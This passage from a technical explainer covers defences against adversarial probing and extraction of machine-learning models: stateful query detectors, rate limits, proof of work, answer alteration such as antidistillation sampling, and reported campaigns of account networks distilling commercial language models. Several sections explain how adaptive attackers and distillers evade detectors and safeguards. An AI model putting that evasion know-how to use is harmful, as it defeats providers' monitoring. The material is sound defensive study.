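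A stricter definition of similarity reduces these false alarms but lets more attack queries through. In Blacklight's own tests on small photographs, lowering the match threshold from 25 hashes to 15, which loosens the definition, raised the false positive rate from 0.0% to 0.74%. Among attacks that made large changes to the images, the detection rate rose from 40% to 95% for one type and stayed at 40% for another.

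Hooda and colleagues studied this trade-off mathematically. Their simplest model is easiest to follow when each query is a single number. Each natural query lies near a different whole number, and the feature extractor rounds it to the nearest one. The detector flags a query if it rounds to the same number as an earlier query. A false positive occurs when a natural query strays far enough from its own whole number to round to a different one. An attack query is a natural query plus a random change with standard deviation β. Then

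detection rate ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false positive rate)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The term 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) is the chance that the change exceeds 0.5, which is enough to move a query from a whole number into the range of the next.

In this model, the share of attack queries the detector can catch depends far more on the size of the attacker's changes than on the false positive rate the operator accepts. With β = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 69% of attack queries. Accepting 10% false positives raises this limit only to 71%, but halving the size of the attacker's changes raises it to 95%.

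The general version covers images and other queries with many values, and works for any feature extractor that roughly preserves distances. The argument has three steps:

1. The distance between two queries' features is at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the queries themselves. The detector flags an attack query if its features lie within a threshold τ of the original's. This can happen only if the change δ has a length of at most τ/K_L.
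2. A low false positive rate keeps τ small. If two natural queries lie a distance M apart on average, τ can be at most K_U × M/(1 − false positive rate). This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average.
3. Putting this limit on τ into the first step gives

detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − false positive rate))

Hooda and colleagues assume that the attacker adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to each value. The limit falls as β grows, as natural queries become more alike, or as the operator accepts fewer false alarms. A higher K_U/K_L raises the limit because it lets an extractor shrink the distances between altered copies while stretching those between unrelated pictures.

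The formula shows the direction of the trade-off better than its size. Attack queries are usually far closer together than natural ones, so the limit is close to 100% even with no false positives. The formula also describes natural queries only by their average distance, which a few cameras sending near-identical frames would barely change. Its false positive rate is for a comparison with one stored query. If two unrelated queries have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a query compared with 100,000 stored ones has about a 10% chance of a false match.

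The experiments are more useful for choosing a threshold. Hooda and colleagues applied the feature extractors from Blacklight and PIHA to random samples from two large image collections. Catching more attack queries always meant more false positives, and this tradeoff got worse for the defender when the attacker made larger changes to the image. Larger changes also made the attacker's estimates of which way to alter the image less accurate, so an attacker who uses them to escape detection learns less from the model's answers.

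### Judging a history of related queries

Adaptive attackers have defeated several of these detectors. Newer designs therefore use more information than the distance to the closest earlier query.

Li, Zhang and colleagues designed Query Provenance Analysis to evaluate groups of related queries. It links each new query to the earlier query that shares the largest proportion of its hashes. If that proportion is below a cutoff, which is calculated from an initial set of about 1,000 benign queries, the new query stays unlinked. An attack gradually builds a large connected group, while most benign queries remain alone or in small groups.

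Each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries but keeps the similarity of linked queries down to 0.3. The group has 199 links and a score of about 60. A customer who uploads five photographs of the same dog, with similarities of 0.8, has four links and a score of 3.2. An average would make the customer look more suspicious, but the sum also increases with the number of links.

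The detector then applies Grubbs' test, which checks whether the highest score is too far above the average to plausibly be due to chance. It removes any outlier and repeats the test on the remaining groups. A small neural network examines the shape of each suspicious group with more than 15 queries. Attacks tend to produce a tree in which many queries surround one image before the search moves to the next, while near-copies from honest users form looser clusters. In a test with one type of attack, removing this network raised the false positive rate from 0% to 5.29% of queries.

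Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the three detectors on six attacks and up to four image collections. In the tests with ordinary attacks, attack queries made up 1% of the traffic.

| Measure | Blacklight | PIHA | Query Provenance Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack queries flagged | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Average number of queries before the first alarm | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

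Query Provenance Analysis flagged 0.04% of benign queries in the tests with ordinary attacks and 0.23% of frames in the video test. It greatly reduced false alarms from benign queries that were nearly identical, and it stopped most of the adaptive attacks that defeated the other two detectors.

The detector needs more time before its first alarm, because a group of queries must grow before its shape becomes recognisable. On small photographs, two of the adaptive attacks succeeded in 20% and 18% of cases, and some of the successful attempts needed fewer than ten queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained the neural network on examples of the attack types used in the tests, so it may do worse against new types. The main adaptive method dates from 2023, before this detector existed, and an attack designed specifically against the detector could have a success rate higher than 4.08%.

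Blacklight performed much worse here than in its original evaluation. On large photographs, it flagged only 3% of one attack's queries, compared with 95% in 2020. In the original tests, the attacker needed the model to give one particular wrong label, but in the later ones any wrong label was enough. This change in goal may explain part of the difference, and a detection rate measured for one goal is a poor guide to the rate for the same attack with a different goal.

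### Following the model's output scores

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) adds the model's own answers to the evidence, because each step of an attack depends on earlier answers. For a camera pointed at a parked car, the model's score for "car" might be 0.91, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.92, with no pattern. During an attack, it might fall steadily from 0.91 to 0.88, 0.84 and 0.79. The provider can use these scores even if customers receive only labels.

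Their detector first collects sequences of similar queries, with a fairly loose definition of similarity. Once a sequence has at least 15 queries, it takes the model's scores for the class it predicted for the first one and applies the Ljung–Box test:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρₖ²/(n − k)

Here n is the number of scores, and ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. The sum covers several values of k. Q is usually small if the scores are independent. The detector flags a sequence if independent scores would produce a Q that high less than 2.5% of the time. This second check removes many of the false alarms that the loose definition of similarity causes.

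Lee and colleagues tested 100 sequences of 50 queries in each of four categories. These are the numbers each detector flagged with a classifier of large photographs:

| Detector | Attacks | Unrelated photographs | One photograph with random noise | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned to this task | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity plus output scores | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

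Tuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but also more than half of the detections. The new detector avoided this trade-off, and results on small photographs were similar. However, among sequences that pass the similarity check, the Ljung–Box test is designed to flag about 2.5% of those whose scores are independent. A hundred sequences per category are too few to rule out such a rate.

Some sequences of queries from honest users also have scores that change steadily. For example, a model would probably become more confident as the self-driving car in PRADA's tests approached a road sign. Lee and colleagues used still images from cameras, which may not test this problem well.

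The detector adds secret randomness to its rounding and to its choice of which image pieces to compare, so that an adaptive attacker learns less about the threshold from its decisions. In tests with 20 images per collection, neither of two adaptive attacks succeeded against the similarity check, even without the output scores. Against Blacklight, the same attacks succeeded in 35% and 55% of cases on large photographs but never on small ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for adaptive versions of these two attacks against Blacklight on small photographs. The two studies used different query limits and possibly other different settings, so an operator should repeat the tests before relying on either set of figures.

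### Malware and other inputs that need not look alike

The distance between queries is a weaker clue when altered inputs don't have to resemble the original. For example, a malicious program only has to keep working after it is changed, while a photograph has to look the same to a person. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) studies classifiers that represent a program as a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether it has a certain feature, such as a permission or a network address. Attackers can change many of these features between queries, which makes the queries less alike.

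MalProtect calculates six scores for each new query and passes them to a small decision model. One score measures the distance to the nearest earlier query:

(average distance in the training data − smallest distance to an earlier query) / average distance in the training data

If two training programs differ in 40 features on average and the nearest earlier query differs in only 4, the score is (40 − 4)/40 = 0.9. Another score measures whether the program shares unusually many active features with an earlier query, since an attacker has to preserve the features that make the malware work. Two more measure whether the total number of active features is unusually high. The last two measure how badly an autoencoder, the kind of network VarDetect uses, rebuilds the program, since the error tends to be larger for programs unlike the training data.

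Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two datasets of Android programs and one of Windows programs. Attackers who saw only the classifier's verdicts reached a peak evasion rate of about 18%, compared with more than 60% in most cases against earlier stateful detectors. Attackers who also had the classifier's training data reached about 20%, and those who knew exactly how MalProtect worked did not do significantly better. MalProtect's false positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone. One of the autoencoder scores influenced its decisions most, and the similarity scores mattered less.

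The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier detectors, because Rashid and Such had to leave out parts designed for images, such as Chen and colleagues' encoder. But it shows that an operator can't simply reuse an image detector on another kind of input. MalProtect's shared memory also holds only 10,000 queries, which a service with ten million a day would receive in under a minute and a half. Checking a query against a full memory took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds in the worst case, and the delay grows in proportion to the number of stored queries.

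## What the gate does when it suspects an attack

A detector gives the gate a score, and the operator has to decide how the gate responds to each level of suspicion. In the earlier example, a detector flags nine extractors and ten honest customers, so any response applied to all 19 accounts affects slightly more honest customers than attackers.

A response is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack exceeds H/(B + H), where B is the amount the response saves if the account belongs to an attacker and H is the amount it costs if the account belongs to an honest customer. If slowing an extractor down saves $100 and slowing an honest customer down costs $10 in goodwill, the gate should slow down any account with more than a 9% chance of being an extractor. If closing an extractor's account saves $1,000 and closing an honest customer's account costs $5,000 in lost business, the gate should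 close an account only when that chance exceeds 83%. The flagged accounts have a 47% chance of being extractors, so the gate should slow them down but not close them.

| Response | What an attacker loses | What an attacker learns | What a wrongly suspected customer experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return less detail | Exact numbers or worked reasoning | That the format has changed | Answers that are harder to check or rank |
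| Slow down | Time | The speed limit | Delays and "try again later" errors |
| Raise the price | Money or computing time | Roughly how suspicious the queries look | A bigger bill or a longer wait |
| Alter the answer | Useful training data | Nothing, unless the change is noticeable | Worse answers without an explanation |
| Refuse | The answer | That the gate objected to this query | An error message, and a reason to complain |
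| Close the account | The account and any deposit | Roughly how long detection took | No service until an appeal succeeds |

### Returning less detail

In the earlier example, an extractor recovered a logistic model's intercept of 0.5 and weights of 1 and −2 from three probabilities with three decimals each. If the interface rounds to one decimal, the extractor receives 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. Their log-odds are 0.41, 1.39 and −1.39, which give an intercept of 0.41 and weights of 0.98 and −1.79. The copy is still usable despite this coarse rounding. For the input (1, 1), it computes a probability of 0.40, while the original computes 0.378.

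Hiding the probabilities altogether makes extraction harder still. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", the same three queries show only that β > 0, β + w₁ > 0 and β + w₂ < 0. Infinitely many models satisfy these inequalities, so the extractor needs more queries to narrow them down. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times more with labels alone. At 100 times more, their average test model would take about 4,100 queries instead of 41, which would cost roughly $2 at Google's 2016 minimum price. Hiding the probabilities would cost a bank that uses them to rank loan applicants much more than that.

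Hiding probabilities also does little against an attacker who trains a copy of the model on labels. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) copied a handwritten-digit classifier using labels for 8,000 images and another 8,000 unlabelled images. The copy was 99.5% accurate, against 99.4% for the original.

Some restrictions apply to every customer, suspected or not. The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues on commercial language models combined an interface feature that lets customers make chosen words more or less likely with another that reports the probabilities of candidate words. The providers responded by limiting what customers could learn from using the two together. Few honest customers need that combination, so restricting it inconveniences few of them.

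Language models can also return less text. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of shortening or altering answers. The model being copied was Qwen3-14B, an open model. The copy was made by training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on answers to 10,000 questions. When Jiang removed the reasoning and returned only final answers, the copy's score on competition mathematics fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its programming score rose slightly, from 91.5% to 93.9%, probably because a program already contains the solution's logic.

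When the defence deleted the working from the original model's responses, the mathematics score of the answers customers would receive fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang concludes that the defence works by destroying what users need. But deleting the working after the model has finished should not make a final answer wrong, so the deletion step probably lost or damaged many of the answers too. An interface that hid the working but kept the answers intact would harm customers less than this figure suggests, though it might also protect less. Cutting answers off at 512 word fragments lowered the copy's mathematics score by only 3.4 points, while the original's fell by about ten.

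### Slowing down and raising the price

A gate can give suspicious accounts a lower rate limit. At 100 queries a day, an extractor needs 20 days to collect the 2,000 answers that Sun and colleagues used to copy a grading skill, and five and a half years to collect 200,000. With 100 such accounts, the larger set also takes 20 days. The lower limit therefore mainly gives reviewers time to find the campaign. It reveals little about the detector, because honest customers who send many queries see the same error messages, but it can ruin a customer's overnight job.

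Dziedzic and colleagues propose charging suspicious users in computing time. Their defence is a form of proof of work, in which a customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before the service responds. The amount of work grows with the information that the customer has drawn from the model:

1. The provider trains a set of separate models on its own data, 250 of them for the digit reader, and these models vote on each query. If nearly all of them read an image as a 7, the answer reveals little and the query has a low information cost. If the votes scatter, as they might for a photograph of a dog, the cost is high.
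2. The gate adds this cost to the account's total and compares the total with what an honest customer would have reached after the same number of queries.
3. It converts the difference x into a required computing time proportional to aˣ. With the value a = 1.0075, the time doubles for about every 93 units of difference. For comparison, 10,000 honest queries to the digit reader cost 2,576 units in total.
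4. The customer's computer solves a puzzle that takes about this long. The gate checks the solution, and the model then answers the query.

To solve the puzzle, the computer must find text that, when added to a given string, produces a hash beginning with k zeros in binary. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the computer needs 2ᵏ attempts on average, about a million for 20 zeros and 17 million for 24. The gate computes only one hash to check the result.

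Dziedzic and colleagues measured the total time that different users of the digit reader would need:

| User | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Extractor with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Extractor with computer-generated images | 2 million | 4.0 hours | 3.2 days | 95.2% |
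| Extractor with images of digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The defence measures how unusual a query is for the model, so it puts a heavy burden on extractors who send unusual images. It put almost no burden on the extractor who made the best copy, because an extractor with suitable images sends the same queries as a customer. The MMD detector had the same weakness when the extraction queries came mostly from real users' prompts.

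Even the large increases cost an extractor little. Renting one ordinary processor for six hours costs well under a dollar, so the puzzles would deter extractors mainly by delaying them, or when a campaign needs millions of queries. Dziedzic and colleagues also tested extractors who knew about the defence. Those who chose queries that revealed less information about the model usually ended up with a worse copy. Against an extractor with many accounts, they suggest setting each query's puzzle difficulty independently of the account's history, but left this for future work.

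A wrongly suspected customer still gets correct answers but has to wait for them, especially on a slow device. A hospital whose new scanner produces unfamiliar images could face the same puzzles as someone trying to steal the model. The method is also hard to apply to a language model, because few providers could afford to train dozens of additional models to estimate how much information queries reveal. They could instead charge suspicious accounts more, but a customer who notices the higher price will want to know why.

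### Altering the answer

Response alteration makes answers less useful for training a surrogate, ideally while keeping them useful to customers. Dziedzic and colleagues describe two early forms for classifiers. Prediction poisoning changes the reported probabilities to misdirect the surrogate's training, but calculating the changes is computationally intensive. Adaptive misinformation gives wrong answers only to queries unlike the model's normal inputs, such as a photograph of a shirt sent to a digit reader. Most customers are unaffected, but the provider needs examples of the unusual inputs an attacker might send.

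Newer methods mostly target the reasoning traces of language models. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the model chooses each word fragment. Because the provider doesn't know which surrogate an extractor will train, it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It also makes a second version of the proxy by moving the weights a small distance ε in the direction that makes it worse at a task such as mathematics. The model then picks each fragment w with a probability proportional to

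exp(log p(w)/τ + λ × [log q′(w) − log q(w)]/ε)

Here p is the model's own probability for the fragment, q is the proxy's and q′ is the worsened proxy's. The temperature τ controls randomness, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Fragments that the worsened proxy favours become more likely, so a surrogate that learns to produce them should move towards the worsened version. Suppose τ is 1 and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "add" and 0.4 to "then". If the second term is 0 for "add" and 0.8 for "then", the probability of "add" falls to 0.40 and that of "then" rises to 0.60.

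In a test by Savani and colleagues, the protected model still solved 70% of mathematics problems, while the surrogate performed worse after training on the model's traces than before. Making the model's choices more random had the same effect on the surrogate only when the model's own accuracy fell to 20%.

However, the text before a correct final answer can still be damaged. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switch to another language after an English question but still end with the right answer. The method is also slow. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading defence took 2.9 times as long as normal generation on one set of mathematics problems, compared with 1.6 times for the paper's own simpler method.

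*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for "defensive output generation", avoids this delay by retraining only the model's last layer in advance. The retraining aims to maximise the protected model's performance minus λ times the performance of the best surrogate that anyone could train on its answers. It keeps final answers correct and pushes the reasoning away from what small proxy models would write. One surrogate scored 22.7 points lower than the comparison model on school mathematics and 39.0 points lower on common-sense questions, while the protected model's scores changed by no more than about 2.4 points. At roughly three times the default λ, the scores of both the protected model and the surrogate fell to nearly zero.

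A provider can keep both the original last layer and the altered one, so a gate could switch to the altered one only for suspicious accounts. Li and colleagues show a typical answer, which contains extra expressions of doubt and redundant checks, and a rare failure, in which meaningless reasoning in mixed languages comes before a correct result.

Trace rewriting uses a second model to rewrite the protected model's reasoning, without changing the protected model itself. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for the most effective rewriting instructions. Surrogates trained on the rewritten traces solved fewer than 20% of problems in two mathematics tests, a reduction of up to 61.3% compared with training on the original traces. The protected model's accuracy rose, by about 22% on the harder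 test, because the second model corrected its mistakes. But the second model had about 120 billion parameters, and the protected model had 7 billion. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect this improvement.

In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared the three methods under the same conditions and found much smaller effects. The table shows each surrogate's average accuracy on six standard tests. SODA uses the same pool of queries as SeqKD but trains the surrogate differently.

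| Extraction method | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS surrogate's accuracy by 3.5 points, but DOGe raised it slightly. No other change was larger than about one point, which is too small to interpret from a single comparison.

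The designers' tests and the benchmark probably differ so much because they measured different kinds of learning. Savani, Li, Ma and their colleagues protected models that write long reasoning traces, and tested small surrogates mainly on mathematics and other reasoning. The benchmark used mostly everyday chatbot prompts, its surrogates started from a capable open model, and five of its six tests were multiple-choice. If a surrogate learns little from the answers, making them worse has little effect on its performance. The larger effects in the designers' tests are still relevant to a provider worried about mathematical reasoning, but the benchmark results don't support expecting broad protection.

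DistillGuard's results for altered answers are no better. Jiang had another model paraphrase the answers, or replaced a random share of them with plausible wrong ones:

| Alteration | Copy's mathematics score | Copy's conversation score, out of 10 | Mathematics score of the answers customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 8.41 | about 72% |
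| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 7.84 | about 75% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 7.63 | about 60% |

Replacing 30% of the answers lowered customers' mathematics scores by about 18 points and the copy's by about one. Paraphrasing also broke some of the programs customers would receive, lowering the share that passed their tests by 9% to 12%, without protecting anything. The copy was already a capable model before training, so it would keep part of its score even if the training data were useless. An extractor starting from a weaker model might lose more points.

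Extractors can also adapt to defences. Allouah and colleagues found that adaptive extractors trained surrogates with roughly 50% higher accuracy than the usual tests suggest, even against the strongest defences. Ma and colleagues tried two kinds of adaptation against trace rewriting, and both made the surrogate worse. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that its changes to writing style still harmed surrogates after a program paraphrased the text.

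Further training of the surrogate is a bigger problem for these defences. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) applied antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut the protected model's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three initially harmed the surrogate. After further training of a kind that AI companies routinely use, the surrogates from the two milder settings performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. The strongest setting had a lasting effect, but only because the protected model's answers had become very poor training material. Javaheri and colleagues consider even a 10% loss probably too much for a commercial service, so none of the three settings gave lasting protection at an acceptable loss of performance. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems.

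### Silent alteration or open refusal

The case for altering answers silently is that the extractor keeps paying for bad data and may discover the problem only after training. An error message would lead it to change its behaviour much sooner. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore treats making alterations hard to notice as part of the defence, and changes only a few influential parts of each trace. A US government advisory of September 2026 also recommends that providers alter the answers they give to suspected extractors.

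Honest customers don't find out either. In the example with 19 flagged accounts, ten honest customers would receive worse answers. If one of those answers gave the wrong drug dosage, a nurse could act on it. Methods that preserve the final answer are less dangerous, but they still harm a student who learns from the working or an engineer who uses it to check the result. Silence also prevents the operator from discovering mistakes, because customers can't appeal against a change they don't know about.

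If the gate openly refuses a legitimate query, the customer loses one answer but can complain or use another service. Complaints help the operator estimate the false positive rate. An attacker who is refused learns that the gate flagged the query, which may help in planning later ones, but refusal still stopped every probing attack in Blacklight's original tests.

Refusal works less well against extraction, since the evidence usually comes from a whole window of traffic. By the time the detector flags 1,500 queries, the extractor may already have most of the answers, and refusing everyone with queries in that window could affect hundreds of customers.

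A provider that refuses a whole subject doesn't need to identify extractors. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a researcher and an extractor may ask for the same proof, so leaving steps out of it harms both. They consider refusal sensible in a narrow, sensitive field. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against answering cybersecurity queries, which reportedly stopped a rival developer from using the model to improve its own model's skills in that field. Security professionals with legitimate questions are refused too, but they know they have been refused and can look elsewhere.

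In uncertain cases, the gate could give the correct final answer with a note that the working is unavailable, without saying which pattern caused the restriction. The extractor would lose the traces, and an honest customer would know that something was missing and whom to ask. Silently giving wrong answers is hard to justify at any realistic false positive rate, especially since DistillGuard found that wrong answers harm customers more than they harm copied models.

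### Closing the account

Closing an account stops further queries from it, but the extractor keeps the answers already collected. If a detector identifies each account after 500 queries, the extractor needs four accounts to collect 2,000 answers. Those accounts would cost $4,000 if each required a $1,000 deposit that the provider keeps after proven abuse.

The extractor can also use each closure to estimate how many queries the detector needs. Chen and colleagues' random delay between alarm and closure makes this estimate less precise, but the account keeps receiving answers during the delay.

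Closing the account of an honest business, such as a reseller, can stop that business's own product from working. Before closing an account, the operator should have a person review the evidence and contact the customer, as Microsoft usually does in its abuse reviews. A tight rate limit during the review keeps an extractor from collecting much more while leaving an honest customer some service.

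## How large providers link accounts and restrict access to reasoning

Closing one account does little to stop an extractor who controls thousands of others. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly sought to copy Claude's skills in programming, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, the skill that Sun and colleagues copied with 2,000 queries.

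Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The services spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replace each account that a provider closes.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of running the "largest known distillation attack" on its models between April 22 and June 5. In September, OpenAI described a campaign against its own models. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

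### Why limits on single accounts fail

The number of requests per account was often small:

| Activity | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, Anthropic's February report | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | over 4,000 | 16,000 | about 4 |

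A per-account rate limit hardly affects a network of 20,000 accounts. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the network can still send 2 million queries a day, so within a week it could match MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. A limit strict enough to stop accounts that send four requests in two days would make the service useless.

Detectors that examine one account at a time do no better. The MMD detector needs a window of 1,500 queries, which would take an account about nine months to fill at the rate of Moonshot's relay. Per-account monitors failed when Khilar spread campaigns over just 50 accounts, and the real networks were at least a hundred times larger.

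The relay's text was probably also hard to distinguish from honest traffic. Moonshot's customers wrote the requests for their own purposes, and in the October benchmark the MMD detector flagged none of the windows that consisted mostly of real users' prompts. A provider has a better chance if it can work out that the accounts belong to one operator, because it can then apply limits to the whole group and pool the group's queries. Pooled, the 16,000 requests to OpenAI would fill ten windows of 1,500.

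### Signals that connect accounts

Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to link accounts and trace them to companies. Each has innocent explanations too:

| Signal | What suggests a single operator | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Many accounts pay with the same card | An employer pays for its staff |
| Timing | Accounts start, pause and stop together | Customers in one time zone start work at nine |
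| Network data | Requests come from the same internet addresses | An office or university shares one connection |
| Request metadata | The same unusual software settings accompany the queries | Customers use the same popular program |
| Prompt structure | Accounts send variations of one instruction | Customers copy a template from a public guide |

DeepSeek's accounts had matching usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic suspected that the operator was spreading work evenly across accounts to get more answers and avoid detection. Request metadata, the information that accompanies a query, helped Anthropic trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

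One example Anthropic gives of the prompts it saw repeatedly tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support every conclusion with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much harder to explain as legitimate use.

A large provider has to combine signals to link accounts, because many unrelated accounts will match on a single signal by chance. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing an internet address, about 50 million pairs will match by accident. If the provider also requires the same prompt template, with another 1 in 10,000 chance, about 5,000 accidental pairs remain. Adding a timing match with a 1 in 1,000 chance leaves about five.

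This calculation assumes that the signals are independent, which often isn't true of honest groups. Three hundred students on one course may send the same assignment from the campus network on the same evening, and they would match on all three signals. If a provider builds groups by chaining links, from account A to B and from B to C, one wrong link can attach an honest company to a proxy network. A person should therefore check the links before the provider closes a large group of accounts.

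The proxy network with 20,000 accounts mixed extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests, which lowers the share of attack queries in any window of traffic. A provider can still link such accounts through payment and network data, which don't depend on the text of requests. These links reveal a common operator but not what the operator is doing. This limitation matters less when the accounts are fraudulent, because the provider can close them for false registration or for breaking regional restrictions without proving extraction.

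Identifying the company behind a network takes more evidence than linking its accounts. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their platforms. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary reseller's customers might also switch quickly, but probably not in such a coordinated way. Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

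### OpenAI's September disclosure

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* concerns attempts to obtain protected reasoning, the reasoning trace that a provider withholds from customers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the activity back to July 1, when the volume was low. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that matched an extraction pattern. By July 28, it had found 15,000 suspicious users and, by its own account, fully disrupted the operation.

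The investigation found nearly four times as many users as the 4,000 who had sent the requests during those two days. Banning only those 4,000 would have left most of the suspected network in place. OpenAI also tightened its controls on new registrations, expanded its monitoring of networks and fixed a bug in how it protected reasoning.

OpenAI did not report how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded. Tom's Hardware points out that the company also did not identify the targeted models or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether one actor was behind all of it.

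CyberScoop found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI told the site's reporter that it was withholding further details for security reasons. That is plausible, since publishing the signals would help future operators avoid them, but it means readers have only OpenAI's word for the attribution.

There is independent evidence that the weakness exists. In early July, outside researchers tested services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found ways to recover hidden reasoning from all three. After the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, they could no longer carry out the same attacks.

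### Limiting where a reasoning trace can go

Reasoning traces are valuable training data, especially for mathematics, as Jiang's tests showed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably stopped showing its Gemini models' traces because it feared distillation, even though prominent early research had used those traces.

A model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so a provider can't just delete the reasoning trace after each answer. Anthropic sends the trace to the customer's software as an encrypted block that the customer can't read, and the software returns it with the next message. The provider therefore doesn't have to store every conversation, but customers hold encrypted copies of the traces.

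Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that ties each block to the conversation that produced it. When a block comes back, the API verifies that the instructions, available tools and messages before it are unchanged. One way to build such a check is to put a hash of the conversation inside the encrypted block, because changing even one word of the earlier text would produce a different hash. If the check fails, Anthropic's API returns an error or, if the developer chose this option, discards the block and lets the model continue without it.

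Legitimate software can fail the check too. For example, a program might replace a long contract at the start of a conversation with a summary to save space. Anthropic offers other ways to shorten conversations, but some developers have to rewrite their programs to use them.

Anthropic introduced the check gradually. It applies only to API accounts created since August 31, 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, because Anthropic saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. It applies to all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The check also covers customers who use the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where Anthropic may not be able to see the queries.

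A second restriction, on four models including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is that only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Accounts are linked if they openly belong to the same organisation, and Anthropic recognises these links automatically. If an unlinked account sends the block, the API drops the block and continues, which may make the next response slower and more expensive.

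Closing an account is more effective if its encrypted reasoning blocks can't be used from another account. An extractor normally keeps every answer collected before a ban, but under this restriction the encrypted blocks become useless. The restriction also protects privacy, because reasoning traces can contain personal information and people sometimes share or leak whole conversations.

Anthropic also prevents older models with weaker safeguards from reading traces produced by newer ones. OpenAI adopted a similar design for GPT-6.2, which it released in November. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the system discards reasoning that follows a rewritten message, and that older OpenAI models can no longer read GPT-6.2's traces. These restrictions apply equally to every covered account, so an extractor cannot avoid them by looking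 like an ordinary customer.

### Catching requests for hidden reasoning

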